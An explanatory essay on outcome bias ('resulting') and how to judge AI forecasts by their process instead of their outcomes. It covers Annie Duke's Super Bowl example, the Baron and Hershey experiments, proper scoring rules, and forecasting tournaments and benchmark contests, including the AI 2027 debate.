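# Judging AI Forecasts by Process Rather Than Outcome: Avoiding "Resulting"

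## What "resulting" means, and the experiments on outcome bias

"Resulting" is a poker term for judging a decision by how it turned out. Annie Duke, a former professional player who had studied cognitive psychology, introduced the term to general readers in *Thinking in Bets* (2018). Psychologists call this outcome bias, and Duke says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 112* that "resulting" is a more intuitive name for it, not a new discovery.

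The habit matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence. Researchers and forecasters publish probabilities that an AI system will pass a given test by a certain date, or do most human work by a certain decade. Progress has often surprised them, and only a small share of the questions have resolved. A forecaster's reputation can therefore depend on a few outcomes, and Duke's warning is meant for this situation.

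### The pass at the one-yard line

Duke's main example comes from American football. Late in the February 2015 Super Bowl, the Seattle Seahawks trailed the New England Patriots by four points and needed a touchdown. They had the ball one yard from the goal line, with 26 seconds, one timeout and three attempts left. Nearly everyone expected Seattle's coach, Pete Carroll, to call a run by Marshawn Lynch, one of the league's best runners. Carroll called a pass instead, New England's Malcolm Butler intercepted it, and Seattle lost. FoxSports.com ran the headline "Dumbest Call in Super Bowl History", and several newspapers published similar verdicts.

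Duke defends Carroll's decision to pass on the grounds of clock management. The clock keeps running after a failed run but stops after an incomplete pass, and Seattle had only one timeout. It had time for about two attempts if it only ran the ball, and passing once allowed a third. The pass risked an interception, but Duke puts the interception rate at about 2% over the previous fifteen seasons. She argues that if a receiver had caught the ball, the same newspapers would have called the play brilliant. Carroll also said on television that week that nobody would have thought twice about the call if the pass had been caught, as NFL.com reported in *Pete Carroll concedes 'worst result of a call ever'*.

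Another play from the same game is close to a test of that claim. A psychologist writing in The Conversation recalled that, with six seconds left in the first half, Carroll turned down a safe field goal and chose to throw for a touchdown. The announcers objected to that choice too, but after it worked, it was called "gutsy".

Analysts who tried to set the interception aside still disagreed about whether the pass was a good decision. Goldner (2015), in *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception*, found a higher interception rate than Duke's and estimated that a run would have improved Seattle's chances of winning by about 5.6%, though the call was nowhere near the worst in history. Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* judged it a bad decision because Seattle was unusually good at the kind of short run everyone expected, and New England was unusually bad at stopping it. According to The Conversation,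 FiveThirtyEight calculated that the pass had slightly raised Seattle's chances.

By Grantland's figures for five seasons, runs from the one-yard line scored 54.1% of the time and lost the ball 1.5% of the time, while passes scored 50.1% of the time and lost it 1.9%. If each attempt is independent, two runs produce a touchdown roughly 78% of the time. Adding a pass raises that to roughly 88%, whether the pass comes before the two runs or between them. The clock is therefore a reason to pass at some point, but not specifically on the first play. The argument for passing first is surprise. Goldner notes that a defence that had just stopped a run would have been almost sure that a pass came next.

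Duke claims more than this evidence supports when she calls the decision "pretty brilliant" in Nautilus' *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017). A 2% chance of disaster makes a play good only if the alternatives were worse. Her criticism of the headline writers still holds, because most of them never compared the alternatives.

### What Duke claims, and what she advises

In the Nautilus interview, Duke describes resulting as drawing "too tight a relationship" between the quality of an outcome and the quality of a decision. She objects to using the outcome as a "perfect signal" when the sample is small. She would infer little about a driver from one car accident, but she is happy to reason backward from fifteen in a year. This is a much weaker claim than saying that outcomes carry no information, although readers (and sometimes Duke herself, when she is less careful) confuse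 the two.

How much a single result reveals also depends on the game. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Duke compares chess with poker. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so the winner almost certainly made better moves, whereas winning an hour of poker shows very little about who played better. She says people go wrong by treating poker-like situations as if they were chess.

Separating process from outcome gives four combinations, for which Shortform's *How to Decide Summary* lists the labels from Duke's later book:

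| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Good process** | Earned reward | Bad luck |
| **Bad process** | Dumb luck | Just deserts |

Duke's standard example of dumb luck is the drunk driver who gets home safely. Her example of bad luck is a chief executive who said his worst decision of the year was firing his company's president. Before the firing, the company had compared itself with its competitors, hired a coach for the president and considered splitting his job. The replacements then did badly and sales fell. When Duke asked a room of other executives, all of them thought the decision had been reasonable. The chief executive still believed he should have known better, and that belief affected his later decisions. Duke's practical concern is that people drop sound methods after a loss and keep bad ones after a win.

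Her remedies mostly involve hiding the result. A player who wants advice on a hand should describe it only up to the point of decision. Someone asking for an opinion should not give their own first. *When Bad Things Happen to Good Decisions (and Vice Versa!)*, a chapter of *How to Decide*, has readers write down why a decision was good or poor, what was outside their control, and at least three other ways things could have gone. Readers also do this for their successes, which is harder because people blame luck for their failures more readily than they credit it for their wins. Farnam Street, a site about decision-making, recommends keeping a journal of what the decision maker knew and thought at the time.

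### The experiments

Decision analysts had long regarded the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet" and should be judged by the stakes and odds. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked whether people outside the profession respect this distinction.

An outcome can be fair evidence of how good a decision was. If a patient dies, an observer may reasonably suspect that the surgeon overlooked something. Baron and Hershey therefore told their subjects everything relevant that the decision maker knew, including the odds, so that any remaining effect of the outcome on the ratings would be a bias.

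In the first of Baron and Hershey's five studies, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect. Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had all shown the bias.

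The second study repeated the surgery cases with 41 subjects and a scale from −30 to 30, and found differences of four to five points. It also tested whether these differences arise because a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. Subjects' ratings of the arguments fitted this explanation when a physician had chosen surgery but not when the patient had, so attention can be only part of the explanation.

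Subjects reading the medical cases could suspect that the doctor knew more than the text revealed. The third study removed that possibility by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one case, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Subjects rated his choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, again on the 60-point scale. Across all such pairs, the gap averaged about 10 points. People who chose the certain option were also rated about five points lower when the gamble they had declined would have paid off.

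In a fourth study, 29 subjects predicted the physician's future competence on a scale of 0 to 100. Their ratings were 3.4 points higher when the outcome was good, even though somebody else had performed the operation. This effect is small, but it is the closest to what happens to forecasters, since readers use forecasters' past results to decide whom to believe next.

In the fifth study, each of 111 students imagined a partner choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 each if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery" deck of unknown make-up. In two of the conditions, the partner tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of reds, than after a red one. So the partner who switched after losing had reasoned better than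 the partner who switched after winning, but the students put more trust in the winner. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose again and one became less willing; after two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

The first study's result is famous, but it came from only twenty undergraduates. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with 692 people recruited online, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. They used only the bypass case and showed each participant one version of it, which is closer to real life, where nobody sees the same decision turn out both ways. On average, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The standardized effect (the difference in means divided by the spread of the ratings) was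 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The corresponding figures from 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, though they are only loosely comparable because the design changed.

Most of the 1988 students who answered the question thought outcomes should not count, but most participants in the 2023 replication thought they should, with average agreement between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale, depending on the version. Those participants' ratings were consistent with their own standard, though decision analysts regard that standard as mistaken when the odds are already known. Only 44 participants said that outcomes should be ignored. They showed the bias too, with an effect of 0.64, but the group was so small that the size of the effect is very uncertain (the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08). The replication also covered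 only one medical scenario and had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so it cannot separate credit for success from blame for failure.

### Hindsight bias

Outcome bias is closely related to hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened believe it was more foreseeable than it was. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which Baron and Hershey summarize, subjects read a scenario, learned how it had ended, and estimated what probability other people would have given that ending without knowing it had happened. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed subjects actually gave.

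Hindsight bias distorts people's sense of how likely an outcome was, while outcome bias distorts their judgment of the decision even when the probability is stated, as the 8% was. A critic of a forecast can easily commit both. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that an AI system would pass a certain mathematics exam by December, and it passed. The critic first remembers the result as fairly obvious, perhaps 60% likely, and then marks the forecaster down for missing it. A dated record of what other people predicted in advance protects against the first mistake but not the second.

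### From decisions to forecasts

Duke tells Knowledge at Wharton that decisions are in essence predictions of the future, so judging a decision is much like judging a forecast. A forecast is simpler, because it gives only a probability and involves no stakes or choice between options.

An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so a single occurrence does not show that the 20% forecast was wrong, just as one interception does not show that the risk of interception was high. In ordinary speech, though, people tend to hear "20%" as "no" and count the forecaster as wrong if the event happens. A single occurrence does refute a forecast of 0%.

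If the outcome of one question does not settle whether a forecast was good, a reviewer can examine two other things. The first is the forecaster's process, which includes the evidence they sought, the base rates they started from (how often similar things have happened before), their model and its inputs, the uncertainty they stated, and how they updated when news came in. A reviewer can examine all of this before the question resolves, provided the forecaster wrote it down.

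The second is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give 70% happen about 70% of the time, so calibration applies only to a set of forecasts. Suppose someone gives 20% to each of 50 unrelated questions about AI. If about ten of the events happen, the probabilities were right on average, and the forecaster expected that many "misses". If 25 happen, the forecaster badly underestimated progress, and bad luck is not a believable explanation. Ten questions would give much weaker evidence. The forecaster should expect two events, but even if every probability is exactly right, four or more will happen about 12% of the time.

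Baron and Hershey could tell the subjects in their surgery experiments that the risk was 8%, but nobody can look up the true probability that an AI model will pass an exam next year. Duke concedes something similar about life in general, where people mostly bet without knowing the odds, as they would on a coin they had never examined. When the probability is uncertain, the outcome is some evidence of what it was.

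## What outcomes and track records can show about a forecaster

How much an outcome reveals about a decision depends on what the person judging it already knows. The subjects in Baron and Hershey's experiments knew everything relevant, so the outcome gave them no further information. Outside the laboratory, a judge usually knows much less, and the outcome is evidence about what the judge can't see. Baron and Hershey point out that people seldom set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Outcomes matter even more when decision makers have a reason to mislead others about what they knew.

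Most readers of AI forecasts see a probability and perhaps a few pages of argument, but not the evidence the forecaster skipped or the estimates the forecaster tried and dropped. Some forecasters also have a company, a cause or a reputation to promote. The outcome of a forecast is one of the few pieces of evidence about their process that they cannot control.

Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, returned to the question of when judging by outcomes is justified. According to a reply by Lipshitz (1995), also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron criticized earlier research for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz objected that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of concluding that it rained because rain makes streets wet and the street is wet. Applied to decisions, the argument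 would be that good decisions tend to turn out well, this one turned out well, and so it was probably good.

A good outcome is evidence of a good decision if good decisions lead to good outcomes more often than bad decisions do. The ratio of the two frequencies, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose careful forecasters give the actual outcome a probability above 50% on 60% of questions, and careless forecasters do so on 50%. One success then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. A reader who initially thought a forecaster equally likely to be careful or careless should now think there is only about a 55% chance that the forecaster is careful.

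### Scoring a probability

Scoring rules can look like resulting because they use only a probability and an outcome, not how the forecaster arrived at the probability. The two most common are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. Scores closer to zero are better, and a forecaster who gave 0% to something that happened scores minus infinity.

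Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. The expected logarithmic score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p equals q, and the score is at its maximum there.

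Other rules that seem just as natural fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between p and the outcome, a forecaster who put the chance at 70% would expect a penalty of 0.7 − 0.4p, and would minimize it by reporting 100%. Counting how often a forecaster lands on the right side of 50% gives the same credit for 51% as for 99%. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) accept that count only as a sanity check.

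Calibration alone is not enough either. Paleka and colleagues imagine forecasters estimating each cardinal's chance of becoming pope in a conclave of 100. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't indicate who is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Because one of the five front-runners wins, their 10% predictions come true 20% of the time, and they look worse calibrated. The informed forecaster still gets the better Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

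An average Brier score shows very little about who is good at forecasting rare events, such as disasters, because even a perfect forecaster can score only slightly better than a good one. Someone who correctly gives an event a 5% chance expects a score of 0.0475, so perfect foresight could improve the score by only that much. On a 50% question, it could improve the score by 0.25.

### How many questions it takes

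Suppose each event in a series has a true chance of 70%. Forecaster A always says 70%, and forecaster B always says 60%.

| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event does not happen (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's Brier score** | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| **B's Brier score** | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| **A's advantage** | 0.07 | −0.13 |

On any one question, B scores better 30% of the time despite having the worse forecast. A's expected advantage per question is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01, which is small compared with the variation due to luck, a standard deviation of about 0.092. After ten questions B is still ahead 35% of the time, slightly more often than after one, because A leads only if at least seven of the ten events happen. After a hundred questions B is ahead about 12% of the time.

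A common standard for telling a real difference from chance is two standard errors, where the standard error is the typical amount by which luck shifts an average. Over n independent questions, the standard error is 0.092/√n, so A's expected advantage reaches two standard errors at about 336 questions. In general, if A is exactly right and B is off by d, the number of questions needed is 16q(1 − q)/d². Larger errors take far fewer questions to detect, so about 37 would be enough if B had said 40%.

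Proper scoring is compatible with Duke's warning about single results, because only an average over many independent questions shows which forecaster was closer to the truth.

### The Olympiad gold medal and the 2022 tournament

Two forecasts of the same event can differ in how well they anticipated it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. Some were superforecasters, who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. One question was when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students.

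AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups thought it unlikely, and in the ordinary sense both were wrong, but the experts gave it about 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. A reader who had thought the two probabilities equally likely to be the right one should now put the chance that the experts' is right at about 79%, and the superforecasters' at about 21%.

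If AI had failed to win gold by then, the result would have slightly favored the superforecasters. They gave failure 97.7% and the experts gave it 91.4%, a likelihood ratio of 1.07, which moves even odds to 52:48. It would take about twenty such results to offset the evidence from one gold medal. Because of this asymmetry, the two groups would have had equal expected logarithmic scores if the true chance of gold was about 4.8%, or roughly one in 21. The experts had the better forecast if the true chance was higher than that, and the superforecasters did if it was lower.

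Nobody knows what the true chance was in 2022. The medal is evidence that it was not tiny, but a critic who treats the medal as proof of a high chance is showing hindsight bias. The ratio of 3.7 compares only these two forecasts, so it does not show that the experts' 8.6% was a good one. A forecast of 50% would have had a likelihood ratio of 5.8 over the experts' forecast and almost 22 over the superforecasters'.

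The same pattern appeared on three benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
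| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, as forecasters on the Hypermind platform had in 2021, and the superforecasters underestimated it more than the experts did. The institute's 2025 accuracy study covered all 38 tournament questions that had resolved, out of 172, and the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce.

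The climate questions help explain how the groups ended up level. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which put them closer to the truth on climate technology and further from it on AI. These questions are too few to show that one tendency explains both results, but they do show that a forecaster's ranking can depend on which subjects an organizer includes.

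Participants outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the institute found only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. A track record therefore needs a baseline, because a forecaster can score well on easy questions without predicting any better than trend extrapolation would.

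The institute also compared short-run accuracy with participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. One possible reason is that scores based on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which would hide a modest relationship. Another is that short-run questions may not distinguish people who expect an AI catastrophe from people who do not. If both give 20% to the same benchmark result, the likelihood ratio between them is one, so the result does not favour either view.

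### Why AI track records are thin

The four AI results together provide less evidence for the experts than four independent results would, because rapid general progress in language models would raise the chance of all four. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be close to decisive, but multiplication is valid only for independent questions. When n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At an assumed correlation of 0.8, four questions count as about 1.2. This rough discount reduces the combined ratio to between 3 and 4 to 1, about the same as the ratio for the Olympiad result alone.

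Correlated questions also favour forecasters who make bold bets. Paleka and colleagues, writing about contests between AI forecasting systems, illustrate this with a hidden coin. If it lands heads, every later flip in a series has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. An honest forecaster who cannot see the hidden coin gives heads a 50% chance on each flip. Two others guess how the hidden coin landed, so one always says 67% and the other always says 33%. The table gives their expected logarithmic scores per flip.

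| Forecast | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Always 67%** | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| **Always 33%** | −0.87 | −0.64 |
| **Always 50%** | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster does best on average across both cases. But in a long series, one of the gamblers will almost certainly win, and the honest forecaster will come second. Human contestants know this, and Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted choosing answers to maximize the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

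In AI forecasting, the general speed of progress works like the hidden coin. Someone who assumes very fast progress and answers every question on that basis will top the rankings if progress is fast, whether or not the assumption was reasonable. Adding more questions from the same years does not solve this. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each, so that one lucky guess about the state of the world helps in only one period.

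Such repeated tests are difficult because questions resolve slowly. The tournament produced 38 resolved questions in a little under three years, and only some concerned AI. At that rate, the 336 questions in the example above would take about 25 years to resolve. The next group resolves in 2030 and includes a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Many of the risk questions run to 2100, and no one could score a correct forecast of human extinction.

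Track records help identify accurate forecasters when results arrive quickly. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied two seasons of a geopolitical tournament, each six to eight months long. They distinguish performance, how well someone did on a particular set of questions, from skill, the stable ability that performance only partly reflects. Before any questions had resolved, psychological measures such as intelligence tests helped predict who would be accurate. As results accumulated, past accuracy became the better predictor.

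Himmelstein and colleagues also found that estimates of skill improved when they accounted for when each forecast was made. Questions get easier as the deadline approaches, so late forecasters can look more skilled than early ones. A 2024 forecast of a 2025 AI result is therefore not comparable with one made in 2020. The study covered only geopolitical questions, and the superforecasters' results on the AI benchmarks give reason to doubt that skill in geopolitics carries over fully to AI.

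Many AI forecasters never entered a tournament and became known to the public only after their forecasts came true. If 100 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about three will get all five right. An article about those three would describe a perfect record, and its readers would have no way of knowing about the other 97.

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), the former journalist Dylan Matthews argues for trusting one such group. In 2015 he attended a conference of effective altruists, a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible, and wrote an article criticizing the movement's preoccupation with AI. He now thinks he was plainly wrong, and he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI back then "much, much more". He also cites predictions for 2025 that Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier Bio Anchors forecast is still in dispute, and Peter Wildeford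 made at the end of 2024. He calls these very accurate, although Cotra and Wildeford expected AI companies to earn much less than they did. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the actual pace at $650–700 billion.

The evidence from 2015 is hard to weigh because Matthews gives no probabilities from that conference and says he does not remember everyone he met. The three people he recalls talking to all became prominent in AI, as would be expected if their later success made him more likely to remember or mention them. He also mentions the Extropians as a counterexample, a group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. Still, he reports that most computer scientists did not anticipate the rapid success of deep learning, so people who took the possibility seriously at the time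 deserve some credit even if they gave no probability.

The predictions for 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, because the forecasters committed to them in advance. However, AI progress and spending were both rapid, so anyone who predicted rapid growth in AI would have done well on most of these questions. The predictions also concern capabilities and money, and the tournament gives no reason to think that accuracy on short-run questions extends to estimates of catastrophic risk. Matthews draws a fairly modest conclusion. In 2015 he would have dismissed a prediction of 30% annual economic growth, but now he is extremely sceptical but willing to hear the argument. The record he describes is strong enough to justify that change.

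## How forecasters review AI predictions after a surprise

With so few resolved questions, it may take decades to distinguish skill from luck using an average score. Forecasters can review a single forecast much sooner, because the reasons behind it usually include several claims that later events confirm or refute. The steps below combine practices from the cases in this section, and none of the forecasters followed all of them.

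1. Recover the forecast as written, with its date, its reasons and the full range of probabilities.
2. Ask what the forecaster could have known on that date.
3. Replace each input with the value it turned out to have and run the forecast again. If the answer is now right, the inputs were at fault. If it is still wrong, the model was.
4. Decide whether the error came from the model, an input, overconfidence, the wording of the question or chance.
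5. Review successful forecasts in the same way, since two mistakes can cancel out.

### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released the MATH benchmark, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. They had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to a 2023 post by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on resisting deliberately misleading images.

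The 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model whose results appeared on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecasters' 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic, even though their understanding of AI would have been the same.

Steinhardt asked whether progress had really been surprising or his forecasters were just bad. The prize pool was $5,000 per question, spread over four years, so they may not have tried hard. Hypermind's interface also limited how much uncertainty they could express. To avoid these problems, Steinhardt looked at a forecast of MATH performance in 2026 that he had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to make, using software that allowed any distribution. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

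Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, gave a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if the interface had allowed a wider distribution. On MATH, he had not used all the width available, and he thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even if the interface had allowed more.

Steinhardt had expected less progress on MATH than the forecasters did, and he believed that most machine-learning researchers expected even less. Few of those researchers had recorded predictions, so his belief about them is partly guesswork. Still, lack of effort and a bad interface can't explain much of the forecasters' error on MATH.

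However, experts and forecasters could all have made the same avoidable mistake. One reader told Steinhardt that uncertainty should have been wide because researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH by 2021. On LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. The reader thought even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was easy to say afterwards. A low median was defensible in 2021, when the best score was 6.9%, but treating anything above 20% as nearly impossible was overconfident.

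In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 and explained his reasoning. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, fell at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but were again far off on MMLU.

Two good results are weak evidence, so Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. On MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger, more capable general models. On MATH, he had identified most of the sources of improvement but forgot that future models would be trained on more data. He also hadn't considered that one of these sources could shrink, as happened when the new record-holder was fine-tuned on far less mathematical text than Minerva. He rated his MATH reasoning "good but not great",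 which is more useful to know than the percentile alone.

### ChatGPT, and how far to update

In mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various milestones. They expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to beat an expert at answering factual questions that are easy to look up. Cotra and Piper judge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. The experts in Grace's 2016 survey had been reasonably well calibrated, though they expected too much progress in games and robotics and too little in language.

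Cotra and Piper conclude that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. They also cite researchers' recollections. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for example, said he had thought a humanlike mind was hundreds of years away. Recollections are weaker evidence than dated forecasts, and surprised experts are more likely to be quoted. But hindsight bias usually makes people understate their surprise, so there is some reason to believe those who admit it.

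Joe Carlsmith, who had written a report on the risk of catastrophe from AI, argued in 2023 that many people were becoming more worried after each new model even though they could have predicted that models would improve. He relied on a basic rule of probability, which says that a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

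Carlsmith's example is GPT-6, then hypothetical. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

If they say 10% today and jump to 50% when the model arrives, they have left out something they already expected.

The direction of an update can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election should expect the newspaper to make them slightly surer, but a 1% chance of a huge fall balances that likely small rise. The rule limits the size of predictable increases. If there is a chance r that an estimate p will rise to x times its present value, then p must be at least r × xp, so r can be at most 1/x. For example, the chance that an estimate will double can be at most 50%.

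Carlsmith's report gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then. Together these implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems were built. He realized he would be more frightened than that once the systems existed, so he raised his estimate without waiting for them.

If someone in early 2022 thought a system like ChatGPT was 70% likely within two years, its arrival could multiply their probability for any later AI milestone by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

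Scott Alexander makes a related point in "Against Learning From Dramatic Events", a 2024 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagines someone who thinks two theories about pandemics caused by lab leaks are equally likely. The chance of such a pandemic is 33% per decade under one theory and 10% under the other, so the overall estimate is a little over 20%. If a leak then causes a pandemic, the probability of the 33% theory rises to about 76%, but the estimate for the next decade rises to only 27.5%. If a decade passes without such a pandemic, the estimate falls to about 20%.

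The update is small because both theories allowed for the event. Suppose instead that the person had been 95% sure of a theory that gave a 1% chance per decade, and had put only 5% on the 33% theory. Their overall estimate would have been 2.6%. After one such pandemic, the 33% theory would be about 63% likely, and the estimate for the next decade would be about 21%, eight times the earlier estimate. Alexander accepts large updates like this when someone had thought an event extremely unlikely or when the event reveals a flaw in their model.

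After the MATH result, the Hypermind forecasters needed to change how they predicted benchmarks. The result's implications for human-level AI were less clear. Lifland moved his median date for human-level AI earlier, to about 2050, partly because of MATH, but warned against updating too strongly on a few results. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters there expected too much progress.

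### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems automate coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent within about a year. A reviewer first has to establish what it was a forecast of. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but that the median had moved later by publication. The authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. They also published a timelines model, but Lifland says they used it mainly to explain their reasoning, not to generate the story, and that changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work.

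The pseudonymous physicist titotal reviewed that model in June 2025, before there were results to grade. It relied on time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. The authors gave roughly 40% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together, including the first, take

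4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months,

after which the horizon is infinite. The starting point makes no difference to that date, so a system that could manage only a nanosecond of work would get there just as soon. titotal found little justification for choosing this curve. The alternative that the authors called exponential also accelerated, because they assumed that AI would speed up research.

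titotal had several other complaints. The authors described fitting a curve to scores on a research benchmark, but the simulation used dates they had chosen by judgment. A widely shared graph did not come from the model at all. METR's trend rested on only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from within a year to never.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted that the graph was misleading, dropped one of their arguments for the curve and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They argued that a forecast this far ahead needs judgment where data are missing, and that theirs was the "least bad" model available. At first they said the criticisms would not move their median much, but later said they might. The two sides argued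 only about process, since neither could appeal to the outcome.

The AI Futures Project published its first results in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

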